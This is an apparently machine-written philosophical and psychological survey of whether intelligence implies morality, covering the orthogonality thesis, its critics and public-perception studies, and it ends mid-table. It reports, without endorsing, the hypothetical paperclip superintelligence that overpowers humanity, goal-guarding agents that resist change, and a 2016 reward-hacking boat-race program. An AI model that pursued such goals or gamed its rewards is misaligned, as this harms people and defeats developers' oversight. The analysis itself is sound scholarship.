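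The usual reply to McDowell is that one can understand an evaluation without sharing it. Williams allowed that an anthropologist could learn to use a community's thick words by imagining its point of view, without adopting its values. A skilled bully has to know what is cruel in order to choose the remark that will hurt most. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka added in 2009 that a thick word may still divide into a description and an evaluation if the description is left unspecific. "Cruel" might mean that an act is wrong because of something about the suffering it causes, without saying what. To apply the word, we would then need some understanding of what makes acts wrong, as McDowell said, but we could have that understanding without caring whether an act is wrong.

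This reply works well against the claim that only people who hate cruelty can recognize it. It works less well for a being that has never cared about anything, since the anthropologist can reason from her own values and the bully knows from experience what it is like to be hurt. Language models may be different. They learn thick words from a huge number of uses by people who did care, and might come to classify new cases as those people would without any concern of their own. To count that against McDowell, we would have to show that the models lacked concern, and we can't tell from a model's skill with the word "cruel" whether it has any.

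## Arguments over whether intelligence brings morality with it

Some people hope that very intelligent machines will be good because they will understand what is good better than we do. This hope assumes that a mind can't fully understand cruelty and remain indifferent to it, or at least that very intelligent minds rarely do. Philosophers have long argued about this, and they have often meant different things by "intelligence".

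### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The swindler with the imaginary copper mine is very good at getting what he wants. Some people would call him highly intelligent, while others would say that an intelligent man would have found something better to want. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, from *general intelligence*, which also includes reflecting on one's goals and revising them. (This is not the general factor, g, which psychologists infer from test scores.)

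AI researchers usually mean the instrumental kind. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than 70 definitions of intelligence to produce their own: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
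- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
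- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, so simple environments count most. Suppose one game takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 5 (real games take far more). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent whose expected reward is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125 from the two. Nobody can work out the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K in every case.

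The formula does not specify a goal, because the environment determines what earns a reward. One environment might reward a doctor for curing patients and another might reward her for poisoning them. If equally short programs can simulate both environments, they count equally towards her intelligence score. A doctor who refused to poison anyone would earn less reward in the second environment, which would slightly lower her score.

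Aristotle drew a similar distinction in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness, he wrote, is the power to hit whatever target we have set ourselves. It is admirable if the target is noble and mere cunning if the target is base. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also a correct view of which targets are worth aiming at. Aristotle thought that nobody could be practically wise without being good, because vice distorts our view of what to aim for. He would have called the swindler clever but not wise. On his view, cleverness doesn't bring goodness with it but practical wisdom does, so we would have to ask whether engineers are building cleverness or practical wisdom.

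### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By "intelligence" he meant the instrumental kind, roughly skill at working out means to ends. He was claiming that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence, a mind far better than any human at almost everything, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

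David Hume defended a related view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that belief alone never moves anyone to act. On his view, believing that a train leaves at nine gets a woman out of bed only if she wants to catch it. Reasoning may show her that the train leaves from another station, and she will then go there instead, but reasoning can't make her want to travel. Hume even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If he was right, a paperclip maker could learn every fact there is, including any facts about morality, without acquiring a new final goal.

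Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom didn't think his thesis depended on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire can override them. A smoker may be somewhat moved by his belief that cigarettes are killing him and still light another one.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower thesis at greater length. He conceded that the original thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will never get anything done. Leaving such goals aside, he claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, and argued for this in three steps.

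Armstrong started with agents that could exist in theory. Hutter had defined one called AIXI, which earns about as much reward as any agent could, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined asking a being like it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would share its goal. If the being would succeed, such a machine is possible even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible for any goal must say that for some goal the design would always fail, even if a whole society worked on it for a million years and faced destruction if it gave up. Because Armstrong counts a society as an agent, they must also say that a rich society determined to achieve the goal for itself could not do so. That seems to contradict everything we know about people, who have organized themselves very efficiently for terrible purposes.

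AIXI is an awkward example because it pursues the reward itself. If it could seize the device that delivers the reward, it might do that instead of making paperclips. Armstrong's other example avoids this problem. He imagined an enormously powerful computer that predicts the results of every possible action and advises an obedient agent which one to take. The same predictions would help the agent make paperclips or cure diseases.

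The second step concerns machines as intelligent as people, assuming we can build them. Some designs have a separate slot for a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and engineers could put any goal there. Neural networks generally have no such slot, so for them Armstrong pointed to the range of human goals. Saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists have all had human minds, and a digital copy of someone's brain would presumably have that person's goals. This is good evidence that human-level intelligence permits very different goals, but weaker evidence that it permits a goal like making paperclips, because even saints and serial killers have a great deal in common. They all felt hunger and fear, for example, and were once children.

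In the third step, Armstrong extended the conclusion to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines. He argued that anyone who denied this would have to believe that an agent able to build a superintelligence could never build one that shared its goal, and that nobody could put a general planning program to a new use. He claimed only to have made the thesis more likely for such machines, not to have proved it.

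### Possible and likely

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, distinguishes a basic version of the thesis from a strong one. The basic version says that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong version adds that the existence of such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing its goal. The entry supports this by imagining an alien who offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and the planning would be much the same if we wanted paperclips for their own sake.

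Neither version implies anything about how many intelligent agents will have strange or harmful goals. A printing press can print almost any book, but the share of cookery books in a shop depends on what publishers think people will buy. Similarly, the goals of AI systems depend on what developers want and on whether their methods work. Some writers have argued that a superintelligence would almost certainly have a disastrous goal because most possible goals would be disastrous for people. This follows only if goals are picked at random, and no developer picks them that way. But developers may still fail to give a system the good goal they intended.

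Armstrong's wording makes it easy to confuse the two claims. In one place he says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about what an agent wants from its intelligence. His arguments support only the first. If, for example, the easiest way to learn to predict people is to acquire some of their concern for one another, indifferent superintelligences would be possible but uncommon. In either case, Armstrong is right that designers can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals and must work on the goals themselves.

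### Knowing what is right and caring about it

People who reason well about physics, law and each other can usually reason at least passably about right and wrong. In 2020 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other as they develop. If so, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral ability without damaging its ability to respond to evidence, and a superintelligence would normally recognize that making paperclips does not justify killing.

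Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no motive to act on its moral answers. It usually wouldn't have a motive to change its goal either, since that would lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, a mother would probably refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children, even if it would also make her happier, because she cares about them now.

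This fully answers anyone who thinks that moral knowledge is enough, but it answers Railton less completely, because he was writing about responsiveness. A system that responds to someone's pain by stopping what it is doing has more than knowledge. Whether systems acquire that kind of responsiveness as they learn other things is an empirical question, and distinguishing knowledge from motivation doesn't settle it.

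People also change their final goals after thinking about them, which seems to count against the idea that an intelligent agent would protect its goals. Dung replies that we could think of people's final goals as their basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which they don't revise. But hunger strikers stop eating for a cause, and most things we would ordinarily call final goals, such as a daughter's happiness, aren't basic drives. His better reply is that people and machines are very different, and the process that fixes a machine's goals may be independent of its reasoning even if the process that fixes ours is not.

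Another argument tries to close the gap between knowing and caring. Dung attributes it to the mathematician Olle Häggström, who set it out in 2018:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is *moral realism*.)
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. (This is *moral internalism*.)
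4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

Many philosophers accept at least one of the controversial premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

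Even if both views are true, they may not show that a superintelligence would act morally. Many internalists say only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow other motives to outweigh moral ones. Their theory is therefore consistent with a superintelligence whose faint reluctance to kill everyone is outweighed by a very strong desire for paperclips.

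Dung then assumes the strongest internalism, on which moral judgement always motivates, and argues that it still gives us no protection, because it affects only how we describe a superintelligence, not what the superintelligence does. An *amoralist* is someone who talks about right and wrong as well as an ethicist does but is completely unmoved. Strong internalists can accept that there could be such people while denying that they make genuine moral judgements, perhaps because amoralists use words like "ought" only to report what others think. Strong internalists could treat a superintelligence in the same way. If it said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

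A realist could answer that a machine with no genuine moral judgements would lack some knowledge, as McDowell's remarks about cruelty suggest, and so would not be superintelligent. But a machine that lacked only this kind of knowledge, and was better than us at strategy, persuasion and engineering, could still overpower us, whether or not we call it superintelligent.

A thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives another reason to doubt that goals are beyond criticism. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much when it comes, and that "Tuesday" is only a name for a day. Most of us think he is irrational. If we are right, perhaps a fully rational being would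 abandon this preference, and abandon the goal of making paperclips for the same reason.

Yet the man has made no mistake of fact or logic, so it isn't clear what greater intelligence would correct. Some philosophers distinguish between reasoning well from any given starting point and responding correctly to what really matters. A machine could become extremely good at the first without ever doing the second. If we insist that a truly rational machine must do both, we are asking for something like Aristotle's practical wisdom, which skill at planning doesn't guarantee.

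### Two meanings in one argument?

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will destroy humanity, uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, which they accept as plausible if superintelligence means much more of our own kind of intelligence. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept as plausible for instrumental intelligence. Because the premises use different senses of the word, they deny that the conclusion follows.

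If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, a mind that surpasses us in everything should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes give them up, as people can. To defend the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to argue that such a mind couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting accordingly. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions. A person brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to wonder whether it was worth doing.

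Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and threatens nobody. It has no information about anything beyond the 64 squares, including what the pieces look like or what computer it runs on. Müller and Cannon ask how a system like this could start to act outside the game and endanger the world.

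The instrumental version is defensible despite this question. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, and AlphaZero doesn't meet it because it is narrow, not because it doesn't evaluate its goal. A machine that could plan equally well in business, politics and engineering would be hard to control whether or not it evaluated its goal. Such breadth was perhaps harder to picture in 2021. A single language model can now play chess, draft a contract and write software, although that doesn't show that it has a final goal.

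Müller and Cannon have a stronger argument about general intelligence, because Dung's reply, that a machine could reflect on its goal but would have no motive to change it, works best for a machine with only one goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reconsider a goal when it conflicts with another. A woman who loves both her work and her children, for example, may decide to give up the work. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have nothing to weigh that goal against, but one with many loosely connected goals might revise them much as we do. Revising its goals wouldn't by itself make the machine moral, since people have reasoned their way into persecuting heretics as well as into freeing slaves. To expect reflection to improve a machine's goals, we need to think that there are moral truths for it to discover and that discovering them would matter to the machine.

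### Bodies and concepts

In Legg and Hutter's formula, K is the length of the shortest program for something, which depends on the language the program is written in. K therefore depends on which *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, one takes as the standard. AIXI relies on the same choice, and Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, notes that changing the machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. He treats this machine as a kind of body, because it interprets everything AIXI does, and argues that every agent's intelligence depends on its body in the same way. But every body suits some goals better than others. A seal's body, for example, is excellent for catching fish and useless for picking apples. Bennett therefore concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent.

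This is a good reason to doubt that we can say how intelligent an agent is without asking what it is trying to do and what equipment it has. It may also count against the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, if that version implies that one design would serve all goals equally well. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who allows the body to change along with the goal. A seal is bad at picking apples, but an agent with that goal could have a monkey's body instead. To show that some goal can't go with high intelligence, Bennett would need to find a goal that no body could serve well. He himself remarks that any policy can be optimal in the right body, which suggests that such goals would be hard to find.

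Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that concepts also link intelligence to goals. An animal that can't do mathematics, for example, can't want an elegant proof. More intelligent agents replace crude concepts with better ones, and may then have trouble saying what they wanted. A paperclip maker that had mastered physics would have to decide which arrangements of particles counted as paperclips, and its original goal might not determine which. Taylor thinks paperclips make most sense as a goal at about the human level of intelligence. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that all goals converge as intelligence grows. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

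She argues that behaviour alone doesn't show which part of a choice comes from beliefs and which from values. For example, two people are deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. For her, taking the umbrella is worth 10 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. On average, taking it is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so she takes it. The second person gives rain twice as much weight relative to no rain, which raises its chance to one in three, but she cares half as much about anything that happens if it rains. For her, taking the umbrella is worth 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 4 = 4.33 on average and leaving it is worth 2/3 × 6 = 4, so she takes it too.

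Suppose one person thinks rain is more likely and another minds it more. If the second person's total for each of two options is the first person's divided by 1.2, they will always choose alike, so their choices can't show us this difference between them. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, we shouldn't assume that values stay fixed, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. But an agent may have a boundary between its beliefs and values even if an observer can't find it. For example, a programmer could store a machine's goal in one file and its beliefs about the world in another.

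### Would competition remove pointless goals?

Even if a superintelligent paperclip maker could exist, it might not last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that an AI's initial goal is as unstable as a pencil balanced on its point, because an AI that uses resources to make paperclips will eventually lose to one that uses everything it has to survive.

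*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted there in April 2026, develops the argument more carefully. It grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a paperclip maker is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect a mind that keeps redesigning itself to stay devoted to a trivial goal it picked up in training. Besides using resources to make paperclips, such a mind would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have none of these burdens. The essay therefore predicts that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, the winners will increasingly aim at greater intelligence.

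Human history gives this some support. Evolution presumably gave our ancestors urges to explore the next valley and to gain status. In societies that know much more, the same drives have helped produce cosmology and abstract algebra, which do little to spread anyone's genes. We still like sugar and sex, however, so intelligence has added to our old goals more than it has replaced them.

The obvious reply is that a paperclip maker has the same reason as its rivals to gather resources and do science first, and can leave the paperclips until later. In the same way, a miser and a philanthropist who plans to give everything away at 80 may invest identically until then. The essay accepts that a patient paperclip maker could do this, but argues that the extra burdens would put it at a disadvantage in the long run. If guarding its goal uses up a thousandth of a machine's resources every year, and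 it otherwise grows as fast as its rival, then after 1,000 years it will have 0.999^1000, or 37%, of what the rival has. That is a serious disadvantage, but the machine will also have had 1,000 years in which to win by other means.

One such means is to win early and prevent anyone else from competing. The essay takes this possibility seriously, but argues that ruling for ever would be intellectually difficult, since the ruler would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. This shows that the ruler would have to stay intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake.

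Competition does not always favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay noted that ants are very successful, and that large numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might beat a few very clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future. Both may be right, since the traits that help a competitor win depend on what it is competing for.

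The essay lists results that would count against its claim, such as agents that pursue intelligence regularly losing to agents with narrow, rigid goals. Its claim is therefore a prediction about which agents will survive. The basic orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, so both could be true. As the author acknowledges, the prediction wouldn't be reassuring even if it were correct. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent might have as little use for people as one that wanted paperclips.

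### From possible minds to trained ones

Dung also offers some evidence from existing machines. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Engineers decide what earns the reward, and they can train a program to become good at earning it for a very wide range of choices. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The program learned that it could score more points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it became skilled at this pointless task and never finished the race.

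For programs like this one, goals and skill look causally separable in a limited sense. If engineers change the reward and repeat the training, they get a program that is about as capable but does something else. The reward can't be just anything, though, because a program learns very little from a reward it almost never receives. Beating Minecraft takes a long series of steps, and an untrained program acting at random would almost never complete them, so engineers also reward intermediate steps such as collecting wood and iron. It is also debatable whether a trained program's goal is the reward itself or something that happened to accompany the reward during training.

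Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only a few could, those abilities would limit the goals that came with them. He is also unsure whether his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways. This matters for language models, which acquire much of their ability by predicting text before anyone rewards their answers.

The case for conceptual separability is much stronger. We can describe an agent that is superb at reaching its goals but has terrible ones, and Armstrong uses the example of an adviser to show in some detail how it might work. Someone who counts good judgement about goals as part of intelligence can still say that no such agent is intelligent, but that makes intelligence and morality inseparable by definition and doesn't help us predict what the agent would do. None of these arguments establishes statistical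 separability, which depends on the machines that people build. Bostrom's thesis could still be true even if every superintelligence turned out to be kind.

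## Surveys of which traits people think go together

Nearly everyone has some idea of which mental traits go together, and people apply these ideas to machines. Psychologists study these ideas by asking people to rate many beings, such as a baby, a dog and a robot, on many mental capacities, such as memory and fear. The ratings measure beliefs about minds rather than the minds themselves, so they could form an orderly pattern even if the beliefs were wrong.

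### Two dimensions or three

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reported the best-known study of this kind. Respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, including a fetus, a five-year-old girl, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked a single question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which of the two characters was more capable of feeling pain. Most of the questions were about 18 mental capacities, and the rest asked for personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. On the project's website, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

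The researchers averaged the answers and applied a form of *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few underlying scales that could account for the correlations among many ratings. If people rate the same characters high on hunger, fear and pain, a single scale may account for all three. Gray and colleagues found two scales. One, which they called *experience*, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and desire. The other, *agency*, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

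Each capacity has a *loading* on each scale, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely the two go together. We can estimate the correlation between two capacities by multiplying their loadings on each scale and adding the results. According to *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loads 0.18 and 0.97. Their correlation is therefore about 0.97 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.97 = 0.32. Desire (0.76 and 0.64) loads more on experience and morality (0.35 and 0.93) more on agency, but their estimated correlation is 0.86. The characters that respondents thought most capable of longing for things were mostly also the ones they thought most capable of telling right from wrong.

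A single scale could have captured most of the variation in ratings. The paper reports that experience accounted for 88% of it and agency for 8%, but these figures seem to describe the scales before the researchers rotated them to make them easier to interpret. (The published loadings imply about 48% each after rotation.) Before rotation, the scale that accounted for 88% was in effect "how much mind does it have?" This may be largely due to the choice of characters, because almost any mental capacity will seem greater in an adult than in a fetus or a dead woman.

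Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that this method shows how people compare characters, not how they think capacities are related. Someone who spends the whole survey thinking about pain never has to consider whether pain goes with joy. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each person to rate one or two entities on 40 capacities. Three of their four studies, each with about 400 Americans, used a beetle and a robot, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. The fourth covered 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

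All four studies produced three scales, called body, heart and mind. Hunger, pain and desire belonged mainly to the body. Guilt, pride, self-restraint and telling right from wrong belonged to the heart. Memory, sight and working toward a goal belonged to the mind. Agency was therefore split between two scales, with moral judgement in the heart and the pursuit of goals in the mind. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey by its original method, they found experience and agency again, so the difference comes from the question, not a change in public opinion.

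The groupings also depend on which beings people rate. When people rated only a beetle and a robot, "doing computations" had a loading of about −0.7 or −0.8 on the body scale, since robots compute and beetles get hungry. When they rated 21 entities, its highest loading was on the heart scale, at 0.51, presumably because human beings both compute and feel guilt. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which surveyed American adults about infants and children, found a scale for social connection and another for negative feelings that had no obvious precedent in earlier work. The division between bodily sensation and thinking has been more stable than the number of scales.

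These surveys provide limited evidence about the swindler's traits. Neither the list of 18 capacities nor the list of 40 included creativity or deception. The 2007 survey also defined morality as telling right from wrong "and trying to do the right thing", which combines moral judgement with moral motivation, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought a being might have one without the other.

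### Where AI systems broke the pattern

Gray and colleagues found that the higher a character scored on the agency scale, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). The higher it scored on the experience scale, the more painful they said it would be to harm it (0.85). Psychologists call the ability to do right or wrong *moral agency*, and the ability to be treated rightly or wrongly *moral patiency*.

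In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds for real AI systems. Each of 975 Americans saw short descriptions and pictures of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AIs and 12 other things, such as a rock, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency.

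The AIs scored low to moderate on agency and very low on experience. ChatGPT's experience score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Among the AIs, more agency generally went with more moral agency, as the theory predicts, but individual systems ranked very differently on the two measures. CICERO, the *Diplomacy* program, had the highest agency score, 39, but on moral agency it scored above only the chess program AlphaZero and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. A self-driving Tesla scored highest on moral agency, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee.

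The moral agency questions asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome, so a high score doesn't mean that people thought the car was good. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about the harm each system could do. A car can kill a pedestrian, while bluffing in a board game hurts nobody, even though CICERO's description was the only one that mentioned deception.

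The break with the usual pattern was modest. Ten extra points of agency went with about 3.6 extra points of moral agency among the AIs, compared with about 4.2 among the other entities. The difference was larger for experience. After controlling for agency, ten extra points of experience went with about one extra point of moral agency for the AIs and none for the other entities. This comparison was exploratory, and each trait was measured with only two questions.

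### Does a smarter machine seem more moral?

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, studied whether people expect a machine to behave well, which is different from holding it responsible. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent agent can have terrible goals, and they wanted to know whether ordinary people assume otherwise. They preregistered nine studies and report 3,895 participants in total, although the sample sizes they list add up to 3,913. The four pilot studies covered only AI, and the five main studies, all with UK participants, compared an AI with a man.

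In Study 1a, 695 people read about either a system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had used many tests and found the character's intelligence extremely high, and others read that the experts had found it very low. The instructions told them to assume the experts were right. Participants then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the character was, from 1 to 7. They thought the intelligent character was more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. The level of intelligence accounted for 11% of the variation in morality ratings, leaving aside the difference between man and machine. Other participants read about the character's morality and guessed its intelligence, and morality accounted for 15% of the variation in their guesses. They thought an immoral Tom was less intelligent than an immoral OmegaAI.

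Study 1a shows only that people expect intelligence and morality to be correlated, not that they think raising someone's intelligence would make him more moral. In Study 1b, 739 people first rated Tom or OmegaAI, described as having either very low intelligence or very low morality. They then read that a pill (for Tom) or a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) had drastically raised that trait, and rated the character again. In the fitted model, raising intelligence increased morality ratings by about 1.1 points for OmegaAI and 0.2 for Tom. People therefore treated the traits as causally connected, at least in OmegaAI.

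"Intelligence" in these two studies included understanding the world, and someone might reasonably think that an agent who understands more will understand right and wrong better. In the remaining studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think only of the character's ability to achieve whatever goal it had. They also asked separately about *moral competence* (whether the character knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes and could justify its actions) and *moral motivation* (whether it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair).

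Participants expected intelligence to improve both moral competence and moral motivation. In Study 2a, which compared high and low intelligence, intelligence accounted for 50% of the variation in competence and 16% in motivation, again leaving aside the difference between man and machine. In Study 2b, which raised the character's intelligence partway through, competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. Motivation rose by 0.8 points for Tom (d = 0.56) and 1.8 for OmegaAI (d = 1.07), where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes.

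Study 3 makes it less likely that these participants changed their ratings only because they had been asked the same questions twice. The researchers asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would affect each trait, using a slider from −50 to 50 with "remain the same" in the middle. Participants could have left moral motivation at zero, but on average they expected it to rise, by d = 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom. They expected moral competence to rise more, by d = 1.25 for both.

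The link was stronger for the machine than for the human in Studies 1b and 2b, but not for moral motivation in Study 2a or for either kind of morality in Study 3. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans, so even a dim person has some, but that a machine would have to work it out. This fits the two studies in which a character changed from dim to brilliant, but it does not clearly explain why the difference between human and machine disappears when people are asked directly about the change.

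People generally trusted the more intelligent AI more, but they didn't consistently think it was safer. The table shows how the ratings changed with higher intelligence.

| Study | Trust in OmegaAI | Trust in Tom | Danger from OmegaAI | Danger from Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Higher | Higher | No effect | Lower |
| 1b | Higher | No increase | No decrease | Higher |
| 2a | Higher | Higher, but by less | No clear effect | No clear effect |
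| 2b | Higher (d = 1.05) | No clear effect (d = 0.12) | Slightly lower (d = −0.17) | Higher (d = 0.29) |
| 3 | Higher (d = 0.78) | Slightly higher (d = 0.22) | Higher (d = 0.46) | Slightly higher (d = 0.20) |

The evidence that intelligence made OmegaAI seem less dangerous in Study 2b is weak, and Study 3 found the opposite. Trust and danger can rise together, as they can with a police dog. Myers and Everett propose that intelligence makes an AI seem more able to do harm but less willing to do it, and that the balance varies from study to study. In Study 3, participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also tended to expect more trust and less danger, which supports the claim about willingness.

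A simpler explanation is the *halo effect*, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others too. Participants may have heard something good about OmegaAI and so rated it higher on everything. The rise in perceived danger counts against this, since being dangerous isn't a good quality. Myers and Everett also argue that a halo should work equally in both directions, whereas raising morality affected perceived intelligence more than raising intelligence affected perceived morality. This was true of Tom in Study 1b, where the effects were about 0.55 and 0.22 points. For OmegaAI, the effects in the same model were about 1.0 and 1.1 points, so this argument doesn't rule out a halo effect for the machine.

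Results may also depend on how the character became intelligent. Tom's pill did not lead people to associate his intelligence with immorality, but Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Mika Koverola and colleagues in which people did associate superhuman intelligence from brain-enhancing technology with immorality.

Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion", but their experiments can't show that it is one, because OmegaAI doesn't exist and so no one can be wrong about its morals. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If so, people who expect a clever chatbot to give decent moral advice may often be right, but for a reason that wouldn't apply to a clever system released without that training. If the public thinks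 intelligence itself makes AI systems moral, it may also see less need to pay for the training.

### Why people join intelligence to consciousness

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses a similar inference, from intelligence to consciousness. His explanation is that we know we are conscious and like to think we are intelligent, so we assume the two go together everywhere. He thinks they differ in kind. Intelligence is mainly about doing things, such as solving a crossword, while consciousness is about being, such as tasting the first coffee of the day.

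Seth traces this assumption to three biases. *Anthropocentrism* makes us treat the human combination of traits as the definition rather than as one example. *Human exceptionalism* puts our species at the top of every ranking, so abilities like language seem to mark a special kind of being. *Anthropomorphism* leads us to see human qualities in things that resemble us only superficially. A machine that talks therefore seems likely to feel as well. Seth notes that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is built rather like a language model, but he has never heard anyone claim that it is conscious.

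This is a plausible hypothesis, but the AlphaFold comparison is weak evidence for it. Chatbots can write about having feelings and AlphaFold can't, so some people may just believe what chatbots write. The survey by Ladak and colleagues also suggests that the bias is limited. The AI with the highest score for experience was Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch but doesn't talk, and it scored only 17 out of 100. Most participants evidently didn't think that ChatGPT's skill with language gave it much capacity for pleasure or pain. But they were reading a two-sentence description, and someone who has regularly confided in a chatbot for a year might answer differently.

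## How the traits correlate among people

Psychologists can measure many of these traits and check whether people who have more of one also have more of another. Their most secure result is that scores on mental tests correlate positively, whether people are defining words, continuing a pattern of shapes or repeating a list of digits. This pattern, called the *positive manifold*, is the basis for the general factor, g. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes that it appears in a variety of populations and doesn't depend on the exact tests.

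### How psychologists extract g

The table shows how four tests might correlate. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape patterns | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
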